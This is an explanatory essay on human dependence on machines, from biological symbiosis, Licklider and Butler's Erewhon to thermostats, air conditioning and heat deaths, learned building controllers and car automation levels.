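# Human dependence on machines before and after AI: phones, vehicles, heated and cooled buildings, and whether AI is a difference of kind

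## What symbiosis with machines means, and what would count as a difference of kind

Human dependence on machines means relying on devices for things that people's bodies or minds once did unaided, or could not do at all. In industrial countries this dependence is close and nearly constant. Boilers and air conditioners keep buildings at a bearable temperature, cars carry people to work, and phones store appointments, maps and much of what people would otherwise have to remember. Since at least 1960, some writers have described close partnerships between people and machines as symbiosis, the biological term for a close and lasting association between two unlike organisms.

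Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used in phones, vehicles, and the heating and cooling of buildings. It has also produced chatbots that answer in ordinary language and agents that carry out errands for people. Some people see AI as the next step in a long dependence on machines that has mostly gone well. Others think it is something new, and that experience with boilers and cars is a poor guide to it. The disagreement affects how much people should worry about AI, and it is hard to settle partly because both sides use their main terms loosely.

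"AI" is itself a loose term. It covers software that learns a pattern from data and uses it to control something or predict what comes next. Ordinary devices have used such software for years, in thermostats that learn a household's hours and phone keyboards that suggest the next word. The term also covers the newer large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text and which answer and reason in ordinary language, and the agents that developers build on them. A claim that is true of a phone keyboard may well not hold for an agent.

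### The biological terms

The German botanist Anton de Bary brought "symbiosis" into general use in biology in 1879, to mean unlike organisms living together. He studied plant diseases and counted parasites as symbionts. Martin and Schwab (2012), in *Symbiosis*, trace how the word's meaning then changed. Within a few decades many biologists were using it only for partnerships that benefit both sides, which is still what it suggests in everyday speech. In 1937 a committee of American parasitologists declined to rule on the meaning and asked authors to define the term whenever they used it. Textbooks have since moved back towards de Bary's definition. His broad sense is more useful for thinking about machines because it leaves open who benefits.

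Symbiosis can be mutualism, where both partners gain; commensalism, where one gains and the other is unaffected; or parasitism, where one gains and the other is harmed. Khadempour, in *A new conceptual framework for host-microbe symbiosis*, treats these as regions of a continuum and stresses that a pair of organisms can move along it. For instance, microbes that live harmlessly on a healthy host can become pathogens when the host's immune system weakens.

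Symbioses also differ in how much the partners need each other. Biologists call a symbiosis obligate when at least one partner cannot survive or complete its life cycle without the other, and facultative when both can manage alone. Nguyen, van Baalen and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the difficult evolutionary transition from the free-living lifestyle to obligate symbiosis* that the need often runs one way, as it can when a parasite needs a host that would do better alone. The need also varies with circumstances. Khadempour gives the example of legumes, which have root nodules housing bacteria that supply them with nitrogen. In rich soil, the plant grows fewer nodules and can do without the bacteria, but Khadempour argues that it would die without them in soil with no nitrogen.

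*The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (Fisher, Henry and colleagues, 2017) compiles published experiments in which researchers removed beneficial bacteria from their hosts, covering 106 host-bacteria partnerships. It measures a host's dependence by how much fitness the host lost, in survival, size or fecundity, for example. Hosts lost 52% of their fitness on average when the bacteria were passed from parent to offspring, against 21% when hosts pick them up from their surroundings or from each other. They lost 43% without bacteria that supply nutrients, against 28% without bacteria that defend against enemies. Fisher and colleagues are cautious about the second comparison, because the harm from losing a defender depends on how many enemies the experimenter lets in. Their method carries over to machines better than most of the biology does, since researchers can switch a machine off and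 measure what people lose.

A few partnerships have gone further and fused into a single evolutionary individual, which natural selection acts on as a unit. The cells of animals and plants began this way, when free-living bacteria became their mitochondria.

### Extension, automation and partnership

The best-known application of the word "symbiosis" to machines is by J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who moved into computing. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) opens with the fig tree and the small wasp that pollinates it. The wasp's larva lives and feeds inside the fig's ovary, so the tree depends on the wasp to reproduce and the wasp depends on the tree for food.

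Licklider's example of the fig tree and its wasp is a good one, but the partnership is less harmonious than he made it sound. It is obligate and more than 80 million years old, yet a single fig flower can produce a seed or a wasp but not both, as Martinson, Hackett and colleagues (2015) describe in *Metatranscriptome Analysis of Fig Flowers Provides Insights into Potential Mechanisms*. The tree needs some of each. A wasp might leave the most offspring by laying eggs in every flower, but wasps consistently use only about half. In flowers from one tree in Panama, the researchers found that the ones wasps favour differ from the rest in gene activity before any wasp arrives, which may be part of how the tree protects its seeds. Two partners can therefore both benefit, and need each other completely, and still have conflicting interests. There are also exceptions to this dependence, since one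 fig species can found new populations with no pollinating wasp present, according to *Polyembryonic or Apomictic Seeds Enable Fig Trees to Establish New Populations* (2025).

Licklider wanted to couple a person and a computer about as tightly, and he distinguished this from two existing arrangements. One was the "mechanically extended man", a phrase he took from J. D. North. The person decides what to do, directs the work and judges the result, while the machine extends the person's reach or improves their eyesight. The person is the only organism in such a system.

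Automation had meanwhile produced nearly the reverse. In some large control systems, engineers had tried to automate everything, fallen short, and left the remaining work to people, who gave the machines more help than they got from them. Licklider suggested that North might call these systems "humanly extended machines".

Man-computer symbiosis would differ from both. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and the computer would do the routine work in between, fast enough to keep pace with a person's thinking. Licklider had some evidence that there was plenty of routine work to hand over, though he admitted that it came from a sample of one. In 1957 he tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures to a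 common measure.

Licklider also saw language as an obstacle. People give one another goals without specifying how to reach them, but they had to give a computer every step and foresee every alternative, because the program stopped at the first one they had missed. Licklider expected that computers would eventually work out their own procedures for reaching stated goals, but in 1960 he could point only to demonstrations in principle.

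Licklider wrote that no man-computer symbiosis yet existed. By his definition, an ordinary car is not in symbiosis with its driver either, because it provides only faster movement and the driver supplies everything else. A heating system doesn't qualify because people don't use it to think.

People who say they live in symbiosis with their cars or phones keep the ideas of closeness, long duration and dependence. They drop Licklider's requirement that the machine share in the thinking and usually, without noticing, the possibility of parasitism. Neither this use nor Licklider's keeps the biological idea of fitness, by which a wasp gains when it leaves more offspring. A phone gains nothing from its owner's attention, though the company that sells it may gain a great deal. If such a machine is a parasite, the party that benefits while the user is harmed is normally a firm or another person.

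Licklider, who wrote the founding description of human-computer partnership, expected the partnership to be an interim stage. He thought it entirely possible that machines would one day outdo the human brain in most of the functions then considered exclusively human, and he conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. He reckoned that this left about five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he said the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. People would set the goals "at least in the early years".

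### The first full debate

People were arguing about where such dependence leads before computers existed. The English novelist Samuel Butler presented the argument at length in *Erewhon* (1872), a satire about a traveller who finds a country that has destroyed its advanced machines. Its chapters on machines give the treatise that persuaded the Erewhonians to do this and the one serious reply. Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, calls the novel an exercise in irony and doubts that anyone can say how seriously Butler meant it. Butler had tried out more than one position. His preface mentions two early newspaper articles on machines, the second from "a different point of view", and he used material from both.

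The writer who attacks the machines fears that they are changing faster than any class of living things ever has. He does not fear any machine that already exists. He observes that when one locomotive whistles to another, a driver still has to hear the warning. But he sees no reason why machines should always need the driver, or why their signals should not develop into speech as intricate as a human being's.

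He also argues from dependence. Without machines, in a line that Atmore quotes, "we should become extinct in six weeks". The six weeks is rhetorical, but the mechanism is serious. Steam power allowed the population to grow, and if it were suddenly withdrawn, there would be far too many people for the old methods to feed. A society can therefore become unable to give up its machines even if no single machine has become dangerous. The attacker reports that many people seem ready to accept rule by machines because the change will be gradual and will bring better food and clothing at a lower price. He rejects this argument. He expects his own horror at being superseded to be so widely shared that the country will halt mechanical progress and destroy the improvements of the last three hundred years.

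The defender of the machines answers that the attacker is wrong to treat machines as separate from people. He calls machines "extra-corporeal limbs" and man a "machinate mammal" who leaves many of his limbs lying about loose. In his account, a spade lengthens the forearm, a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once, and a man's memory goes in his pocketbook. The last example anticipates the extended mind thesis, the modern claim that some tools outside the body are literally parts of a person's mind. On this view, asking whether machines will conquer people makes as little sense as asking whether legs will. But the defender also worries that machines, by evening out people's powers and easing competition, might let the human body degenerate until it is a mere remnant.

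The comparison with a limb is convincing for a spade, because the digger directs every stroke. It gets weaker as the device makes more of the decisions. The attacker chooses examples of that kind, such as the governor, which automatically regulates a steam engine's power. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different machines in mind.

The phrase that fits the modern dispute comes from Butler's attacker. He concludes that a machine's life differs from a human being's in a way that is "rather of degree than of kind", but adds that "differences in kind are not wanting". An animal, for example, has more provision for emergencies, where a machine goes from bad to worse. He is comparing machines with people, not new machines with old ones. He finds the thought alarming because if only degree separates a steam engine from a man, enough improvement will close the gap. People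 who call AI "only a matter of degree" today usually mean to reassure, but the phrase isn't reassuring by itself.

### Four relations between people and devices

Both of Butler's writers speak of machines as one class. Don Ihde, an American philosopher born in 1934, distrusted general claims about technology and studied how particular devices mediate between a person and the world. He distinguished four relations, and FutureLearn's *What can we learn from Don Ihde?*, a course text from the University of Twente, gives a schema for each. In these schemas, brackets group the device with the person or with the world, and the arrow points to what the person attends to.

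| Relation | Schema | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (human – technology) → world | Talking to a friend through a phone |
| Hermeneutic | human → (technology – world) | Reading an MRI scan of a brain |
| Alterity | human → technology (world) | Getting money from a cash machine |
| Background | human (technology / world) | Warm air from a heating system |

In an embodiment relation, the person stops noticing the device and acts through it. In a hermeneutic relation, the person reads the device like a text to learn about something else. In an alterity (otherness) relation, the person deals with the device itself as if it were another party, though Ihde held that it only seems to be one, even when it is a voice assistant. In a background relation, the person is busy with something else while the device shapes the surroundings.

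Joaquim Braga, in a chapter of Božič's *Thinking Togetherness* (2023), notes that people sometimes perceive the influence of a background machine only when it or its power supply fails. Braga also quotes Ihde's story about a church in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that installed a very advanced air conditioner. The congregation still felt hot, although the temperature and humidity readings were fine. An engineer eventually realised that nobody could hear the machine. Once there was an artificial fan noise, everyone felt comfortable.

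One device can stand in several of these relations. People talk through a phone, and its notification sounds are also background to other people's conversations. The scheme sorts devices by how people experience them, so it leaves out who decides what a device does and who profits from it. Two devices that feel the same to use can differ in both.

### Degree, kind and threshold

A machine differs in degree from earlier machines if it has more or less of a property they already had, as a faster car does compared with a slower one. It differs in kind if it has a property or relation that earlier machines lacked. Threshold effects are hard to classify because the difference is one of degree but is large enough to make the whole system behave in a new way.

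The freezing of water shows why it is awkward to separate differences of degree from differences of kind. Water cooled from 20°C to 1°C still pours and takes the shape of its pan. If it keeps losing heat, it begins to freeze at 0°C. The cause is the same loss of heat as before, but thick ice will bear a person's weight, and liquid water will not at any temperature. We can correctly call this a difference of degree, because the water has only lost more heat, or a difference of kind, because it has become rigid.

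A claim that AI differs from older machines in degree or in kind therefore means little until the speaker names the property. Showing that every step was small does not settle much, because small steps can cross a threshold. It is also a mistake to use the word "threshold" to justify any claim of novelty. Anyone who invokes one should be able to say which quantity grew and what new behaviour appeared. Butler's attacker can do both. The quantity is the number of people who depend on steam to live, and the new behaviour is that switching off the engines no longer returns people to their old way of life.

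### Five questions

Five questions make it possible to compare a boiler with a phone or an AI agent.

1. **Who sets the goal?** Licklider reserved this for people, with his proviso about the early years.
2. **Who chooses the means?** A passenger who names a destination and a driver who makes every turn may have the same goal, but the driver has much more control over how to reach it.
3. **Whose interests does the machine serve?** The user's, the maker's, an advertiser's or an employer's, and often several at once. Figs and wasps are a reminder that a real benefit to both sides does not rule out a conflict between them.
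4. **Can the person take the task back?** This is the biologist's distinction between facultative and obligate. The answer depends on whether people still have the skill, and also on whether the older tools and arrangements still exist for them to use.
5. **What fails when the machine stops?** It may be somebody's convenience, somebody's safety, or the supply of food to a city.

How hard a machine is to give up doesn't necessarily depend on how much people let it decide. A household may be unable to get through a hard winter without a heating system that decides almost nothing. Someone who could easily give up a chatbot may still let it choose most of the ways they pursue their goals.

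## Heating and cooling: from the thermostat to learned control

Most people in industrial countries rely on heating or cooling every day and seldom think about it, which makes it a standard example of a background relation. Engineers have run much the same boilers and chillers with a simple switch, then with hand-written rules, and more recently with software that learns, which makes it unusually easy to see what the learning changed.

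### The thermostat's loop

A thermostat uses feedback control, which means measuring a result, comparing it with a target and acting to shrink the gap. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 21 °C in winter, and the manufacturer has built in a margin of half a degree on either side.

1. The room is at 21.5 °C and the boiler is off. Heat leaks out through the walls and windows, and the temperature falls.
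2. The room passes 21 °C. Nothing happens yet.
3. At 20.5 °C the thermostat switches the boiler on.
4. The room warms up and passes 21 °C again. The boiler keeps running.
5. At 21.5 °C the thermostat switches the boiler off, and the cycle starts again.

Without the margin, the boiler would start and stop every few moments as the temperature wavered around 21 °C.

Now suppose the room loses 1 °C an hour and the boiler, when it runs, adds 3 °C an hour. The room takes an hour to cool from 21.5 to 20.5 °C. It then gains a net 2 °C an hour, so it takes half an hour to warm up, and the boiler runs for a third of the time. On a colder night the room might lose 2 °C an hour. Cooling then takes half an hour and warming takes an hour, so the boiler runs for two thirds of the time. The thermostat makes this adjustment without any information about the weather. The same thing would happen if someone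 had left a window open, because the loop corrects for lost heat whatever the cause. But if the room loses 4 °C an hour, it gets colder even with the boiler running constantly.

The person in the room chooses the temperature, and the thermostat's designer chose how to maintain it, with one rule and one switch. Philosophers have argued about whether even a device this simple has beliefs, but people can predict what it will do without settling that question.

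### Life indoors

In the early 1990s, interviewers telephoned 9,386 people across the United States and recorded where each of them spent a 24-hour day. Klepeis and colleagues (2001), in *The National Human Activity Pattern Survey*, reported that these people spent 87% of their time in buildings and about 6% in vehicles, which leaves about an hour and forty minutes a day outdoors. The survey is old, but later ones in Canada gave similar results. *Effects of Age, Season, Gender and Urban-Rural Status on Time-Activity* reports that people there spent 88.9% of the day indoors. Cholowsky, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Consequences of changing Canadian activity patterns since the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 4,009 households and found that the share was 84–86% both before and after the pandemic began. The share of time people spent in their own homes rose from 66.4% to 77%, while the share in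 other buildings fell.

Deaths in hot weather are better evidence of dependence on machines than time spent indoors, since walls and a roof give shelter without any machines. Barreca, Clay and colleagues (2016), in *Adapting to Climate Change*, matched monthly death counts for American states from 1900 to 2004 with daily temperatures. They compared each state with itself in the same month of other years, for example an Illinois July with several very hot days against Illinois Julys with fewer. They also allowed for nationwide changes and gradual trends in each state. Because a heat wave may kill some people who would have died a week or two later anyway, they added up the effects over two months.

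One extra day averaging above 90°F (32°C) raised a US state's death rate for the month by 2.16% between 1931 and 1959, but by only 0.34% between 1960 and 2004. The effect of all days averaging above 80°F (27°C) on death rates fell by about 75% over the century, almost entirely after 1960, which means about 20,000 fewer deaths a year. Meanwhile, the share of American homes with air conditioning rose from 12% in 1960 to 87% in 2004.

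Barreca and colleagues credit home air conditioning with essentially the whole decline. Their evidence is not experimental, but several checks support their conclusion. Air conditioning did not change how cooler days affected deaths, and it did not affect deaths from causes unrelated to heat, such as car accidents. It protected people over 65 more than younger people. The number of doctors and the spread of electricity did not explain the decline.

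Sera, Hashizume and colleagues (2020), in *Air Conditioning and Heat-related Mortality*, also found that air conditioning protects people from heat, but they attributed about a sixth as much of the American improvement to it as Barreca and colleagues did. They studied 311 places in Canada, Japan, Spain and the United States between 1972 and 2009. In the American places, the share of deaths due to heat fell from 1.70% to 0.53%, and they attributed only 16.7% of that fall to the spread of air conditioning. The dates may explain part of the disagreement, since Barreca and colleagues found the steepest drop between the 1950s and the 1960s, but probably not all of it, because many American homes got air conditioning after 1972.

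*The 2021 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* estimates that air conditioning prevented about 195,000 heat deaths worldwide among people aged 65 and over in 2019, when about 345,000 died from heat. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the protective effect it assumes. The report also says that air conditioning adds to greenhouse gas emissions and urban heat, which increase the need for cooling.

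In *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk*, Stone, Gronlund and colleagues (2023) simulated a blackout in three American cities, a rough counterpart to the experiments in which biologists measured dependence by removing bacteria from their hosts. They took a past five-day heat wave from each city, cut the power everywhere for 48 hours, and restored it gradually over the next 72. They then estimated the temperature each resident would experience hour by hour, indoors and out. The blackout raised the average from 26.3 to 32.7 °C in Phoenix, where 99% of homes have central air conditioning, and from 25.9 to 28.1 °C in Atlanta.

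In the model, the blackout more than doubled heat deaths across the three cities. About 3% of Atlanta's population needed medical attention, compared with more than half of Phoenix's. Almost 13,000 people died in Phoenix, according to KJZZ's *Blackout during Phoenix heat wave could kill thousands* (2023), and the city had about 3,000 emergency beds. The model may be too pessimistic, since it assumes everyone stays home during the blackout, and some people would leave. Still, the gap between the cities resembles Khadempour's legumes, which can do without their bacteria in rich soil but not in poor soil. For many people, air conditioning is a convenience in Atlanta but closer to a requirement for survival in Phoenix in July.

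An air conditioner from the 1960s with a mechanical thermostat would leave people just as exposed when the power failed.

### Locked thermostats and stuck beds

People can also lose control of a cooling system that is working. On 30 August 2022, with temperatures in Colorado in the 90s Fahrenheit (above 32 °C), Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's house near Denver. The thermostat showed a message about an "energy emergency", and he could not change the setting from 78 or 79°F (about 26 °C). Xcel Energy, the electricity company, had locked the thermostats of about 22,000 customers for several hours, as Denver7 reported in *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. Some people said their homes had reached 88°F (31 °C).

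The customers had all joined a voluntary programme called AC Rewards, which paid them $100 for enrolling and $25 a year. In exchange, Xcel could adjust their thermostats when electricity demand was high. The adjustments are usually small. In an example from Seattle City Light, which runs a similar scheme, the utility raises a thermostat from 69 to 71°F at five o'clock on a summer afternoon and puts it back at eight. Xcel's customers could normally opt out of an adjustment, but WPXI (2022) reported an exception for rare system emergencies. Xcel had never used the exception before in the programme's six years. The first use affected roughly half of the customers enrolled, who numbered about 45,600 according to KNSI (2022).

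Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo, hot weather, and heavy use of air conditioning. He defended the lock as part of a deal that customers had chosen for the money and that made the system more reliable for everyone. He mentioned no plan to change the terms. Talarico replied that he had no idea the company could lock him out, and that to him an emergency meant danger to life or limb.

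Both have a point. A few hours at 88°F are much less dangerous than the blackout that Stone and colleagues simulated, and if the lock helped prevent one, the people whose thermostats were locked benefited too. But a person can sign up for a discount without understanding that they are giving up the override on a hot day. The feedback loop still worked, with each thermostat measuring, comparing and switching as before, but the company had set the target. Of the five questions, the lock changed the answer only to who sets the goal, and that was enough to make people feel they had lost control of their homes.

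The second case began around 3 a.m. Eastern time on 20 October 2025, when a cluster of computers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, went down. One affected customer was Eight Sleep, which makes a mattress cover called the Pod that warms or cools the person lying on it. The Pod's Autopilot software adjusts the temperature through the night using a learned model that runs on rented computers, not in the bed. During the outage, beds stayed at their last setting, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243*. Some people were too hot, and others had adjustable bases stuck in a sitting position. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* reports that one woman had to unplug her bed from the wall.

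These beds malfunctioned without anyone taking control of them. The owners' commands had to travel through Amazon's computers to reach a mattress a few feet away, and for some hours they couldn't get through. Xcel could at least point to terms its customers had accepted. Owners of Eight Sleep beds had bought the hardware and, according to Slashdot's *Smart Beds Malfunctioned During AWS Outage* (2025), also needed a subscription costing $199 to $399 a year for temperature control. Eight Sleep later wrote of an "implicit agreement" with its customers, and its chief executive, Matteo Franceschetti, apologised.

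Eight Sleep began releasing an outage mode the next day, its co-founder Alexandra Zatarain told The Verge (reported in BNN Bloomberg, 2025). According to the company's *Making the Pod outage-proof*, the phone app can now connect directly to the bed over Bluetooth, letting the owner turn it on or off, change the temperature and lower the base. Autopilot still stops, because detecting sleep stages takes more computing than the bed can do. In a cloud outage, the owner can't enable the fallback, so Eight Sleep's staff have to do it.

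This was only partly a failure of AI, although the incident database lists it as one. Autopilot stopped because it depended on the learned model, but people couldn't turn the heat down because Eight Sleep had sent the manual controls along the same route as the AI. The speed of the repair suggests that the company never needed to do this. A household deciding whether to buy such a device might ask what still works when the internet is off. The same question applies to devices without AI, such as a door lock.

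### From a switching rule to a quantity

The thermostats in Colorado followed a rule that someone had written, which was to switch on the cooling when the room got too hot. With a learned controller, designers instead choose a quantity to minimize, and the software works out from data which actions do that. In a building, the quantity usually has to account for both energy use and comfort, because a controller that minimized only energy use would leave the air conditioner off.

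One common way to combine them is to add them up:

total = energy cost + λ × discomfort

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much a unit of discomfort counts relative to a unit of cost. Suppose that on a hot afternoon the controller can cool an office to 24 °C, with a cost of 3 and a discomfort of 1, or to 27 °C, with a cost of 1 and a discomfort of 4.

| Setting | Energy cost | Discomfort | Total if λ = 0.5 | Total if λ = 1 |
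|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 °C | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 27 °C | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

With λ at 0.5, the controller sets the temperature to 27 °C, because the total there is 3, compared with 3.5 at 24 °C. With λ at 1, it sets the temperature to 24 °C. The extra cooling costs 2 more and removes 3 units of discomfort, so the controller chooses 24 °C when 3λ is more than 2, that is, when λ is above 2/3.

The building and the weather don't determine the right value of λ, so whoever sets it decides who is hot. A landlord who pays the electricity bill and lives elsewhere has a reason to set λ low, while the tenants on the top floor would set it high. The discomfort score involves a similar choice, because a score of 4 might be an average over a building where most people hardly notice the heat and one elderly tenant is in danger.

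The dividing line also depends on the price of energy. If electricity doubles in price, the two costs become 6 and 2, and the line moves from 2/3 to 4/3. A controller with λ at 1 would then let the office warm up to 27 °C. Much the same outcome annoyed people in Colorado, but here nobody has locked the thermostat and it need not show a message, so the occupants may notice only that the office is warmer on expensive days.

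### Tests in real buildings

The best-known early work, from 2016 and 2018, was on Google's data centres, the halls of computers that run its services. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a system built by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted the effects of different cooling actions, and chose the one that should use the least energy within safety limits. The review calls this reinforcement learning, in which software improves its choices by acting and scoring the results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it was more than predictive control. The label makes little difference to the person being cooled, since either method starts from a quantity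 to minimise. A data centre is an easy first case because its demand for cooling is fairly steady and the system has to cool computers rather than keep people comfortable.

Offices and flats are harder. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind and Google tried a similar system with Trane, a company that supplies building controls, at a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site the software ran the chiller plant, the machinery that makes cold water for the air conditioning. Trane's existing controller used hand-written rules for when to switch machines on and what temperatures to aim for.

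Every five minutes the new controller took 50 measurements and considered about 100,000 possible combinations of settings, predicting each one's energy use and effect on conditions in the plant. It discarded any combination likely to break a limit and usually chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. Occasionally it tried a combination whose results were less certain, to learn more. The engineers retrained it every day on all the data collected so far.

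Luo and colleagues told the software to minimise energy use alone, subject to 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting conditions. They did not use a λ for comfort because they would have had to specify how bad each breach of a limit would be, and they found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values". The building's own management system also checked each command and could alter it before it reached the equipment.

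A limit is a cruder substitute for λ. The controller ignores discomfort up to the limit and has to avoid anything beyond it. In the office example, a ceiling of 26 °C would force the controller to choose 24 °C however much the electricity cost, and a ceiling of 28 °C would lead it to choose 27 °C however little that saved. The managers who set the limits at the two sites were therefore deciding how warm people could get, and they found it difficult. They could judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they couldn't list every unacceptable situation in advance. Some of their limits were so tight that the old controller broke them as well, and some combinations left the software with no permitted action. Luo and colleagues spent a lot of time with Trane revising the limits.

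The engineers alternated the two controllers daily for three months at each site. They excluded the first two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed building, and it kept within the comfort limits about as often as the old one. Luo and colleagues think it would save more in an average building, because they had tuned the old controller before the trial. However, it saved less in hot weather and when demand was high, which is when cooling matters most. Neither trial covered a full year.

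Some of the savings came from a trade-off that the old rules had not exploited. In certain conditions, the software used more power in the cooling towers to make their water colder, which let the chillers run more efficiently and lowered total power use. A thermostat could not make this trade-off because it has only one switch. An engineer could have found it and written it into the rules, so the difference looks like one of degree. But it is less familiar for a plant to run in a way that nobody had to choose beforehand.

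The people in the buildings did not come to depend on the learned controller, however. Every other day the engineers switched back to the old controller, which did the job but with a larger electricity bill. They could not have done without the chillers in the same way, because people depended deeply on the cooling itself. The AI was the part they could most easily give up. That could change if owners stopped maintaining the old controller's rules, or if the engineers who understood them retired.

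*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that two field experiments are not a lasting rollout. Other companies have since gone beyond field experiments. According to the 2024 review of safe reinforcement learning, the Canadian telecoms company TELUS and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre, launched a system to cut the energy TELUS uses to cool its network sites. They trained the software on a simulated copy of a building so that errors during training would not affect the real one.

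### Language models in the control room

More recently, researchers have tried large language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) operations. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies published between 2023 and March 2026. Only four reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained operation. The reviewers judged no system ready for the industry to adopt, rated three as near-term prospects, and classed the other 63 as research.

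The review's most striking result comes from Sawada and colleagues, who ran a trial of about seven and a half weeks with 30 workers in a real office. A model chose the temperature settings using heat maps of the office, sensor readings and the workers' feedback. The researchers reported energy savings of 47.9% and a 26.4% improvement in comfort. Those savings are several times what Luo and colleagues found, but the two results aren't closely comparable because savings depend heavily on how wasteful the earlier control was. A few weeks in one office is also a small test. The use of feedback may be more interesting than the savings. In the Trane trials, building managers had to turn comfort into numerical limits. A worker who can tell the system that it is stuffy by the window has some influence over the trade-off between energy and comfort, provided that whoever runs the system allows complaints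 to affect the settings.

Neubauer and colleagues don't recommend handing the controls to language models yet. They cite one system whose recommendations varied from run to run. Another became almost perfect at diagnosing faults in one type of equipment but needed separate training for others. They see more immediate use in paperwork. A large building may have thousands of sensors and switches with cryptic names that differ between manufacturers, and language models can help to sort these out, search the manuals or draft a computer model of the building. One group of four AI agents cut the time needed to draft such a model from four hours to nine minutes. The reviewers still favour older methods for moment-to-moment control, with a language model at most advising or explaining, and a person supervising.

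Even those older learning methods are uncommon in everyday use, and most of their good results come from simulations. According to Neubauer and colleagues, operators are reluctant to trust a controller that they can't interpret or override, and it is often unclear who would be liable if it went wrong. Many buildings are also decades old and poorly documented, and connecting a new controller to one often takes more effort than the expected energy savings justify.

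## Cars: from the driver's controls to the driverless taxi

Driving involves much closer physical interaction with a machine than sitting in a heated room does. A driver constantly adjusts the car with hands and feet, and after some practice stops thinking about the pedals and focuses on the road. In Ihde's terms, this is an embodiment relation. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty observed in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) that an experienced driver can see whether the car will fit through a gap without comparing the two widths, much as people walk through doorways without measuring themselves.

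Neuroscientists have looked for a physical basis for this, mostly by studying the use of simpler tools. In *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones*, Iriki, Tanaka and Iwamura (1996) trained monkeys to pull in food with a rake and recorded from brain cells that respond both to a touch on the hand and to things the monkey sees near it. After some raking, a number of these cells also responded to things near the rake. *Tool-use induces morphological updating of the body schema* (Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues, 2009) reports a similar effect in people. After using a long mechanical grabber, volunteers reached for things with their bare hand as though their arm had grown.

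Holmes (2012), in *Does tool use extend peripersonal space?*, argues that people in these experiments may be paying more attention to the tip of the tool, rather than their brains redrawing the body. There is even less evidence about cars. Moeller, Zoppke and Frings (2016) report in *What a car does to your perception* that people sitting in a car judged distances to be shorter than people standing outside it did. That fits the idea of a longer reach, but it does not come close to showing that a driver's brain treats the bumper as part of the body.

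The layout of towns creates another kind of dependence. In much of the United States, developers have built homes, shops and workplaces miles apart, with few buses between them. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2022, about 69% of workers usually drove to work alone, another 9% shared a car, and 3% took public transport. Only about 8% of households had no car. These figures measure car use, and some of those drivers could have managed without a car.

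People's need for cars shows more clearly in what happens when they stop driving. *Driving Cessation and Health Outcomes in Older Adults* (Chihuri, Mielenz and colleagues, 2016) pooled studies and found that giving up driving was associated with nearly double the risk of depressive symptoms. Poor health often leads people to stop driving, so it probably explains some of the difference. But people who stop driving in a town built for cars still live far from the shops, which leaves them worse off than people in a walkable town who never had a car.

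### Handing over the controls

Car makers began handing parts of driving to machines decades before anyone called such systems AI. Anti-lock brakes, which spread from the late 1970s, help keep wheels from locking under hard braking. A locked wheel stops turning and slides, and a sliding front wheel can't steer. The system compares the wheels' speeds, eases the brake on any wheel about to lock and reapplies it, several times a second.

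Electronic stability control followed in the 1990s. It compares the direction the driver is steering with the direction the car is turning. If the car starts to skid, the system brakes individual wheels to bring it back into line. The driver could not do this unaided, because the car has no pedal for braking a single wheel. The driver still decides where the car should go, but for a second or two the system controls part of how it gets there.

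Cruise control works like a thermostat for speed. The driver sets it to 60 mph, and when the car slows on a hill, the device opens the throttle. The adaptive version also measures the distance to the car in front and slows the car to keep a gap.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, explains the higher levels in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

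| Level | What the system does | Who must watch the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns the driver or intervenes briefly, as anti-lock brakes do | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, at all times |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Nobody, but someone in the driver's seat must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions | Nobody |
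| 5 | Drives in all conditions | Nobody (no such car exists yet) |

Car makers sell Level 2 systems widely, including General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, but Level 3 cars are very rare. The two can feel identical to the driver because both steer themselves on a motorway. However, only the Level 2 driver has to keep watching the road while the system is steering, and a driver who misunderstands this may look away.

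### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the trouble with this arrangement in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks they couldn't automate, which are usually the hardest. Licklider had also left rare events to people, and he thought this was a sensible use of their talents.

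Bainbridge pointed out that the arrangement undermines the attention and skill it depends on. People cannot watch a screen on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour and still reliably notice when something does. Operators also lose skills they don't use, so a former expert who has spent years supervising may be a beginner again when the machine hands back control. That will happen when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

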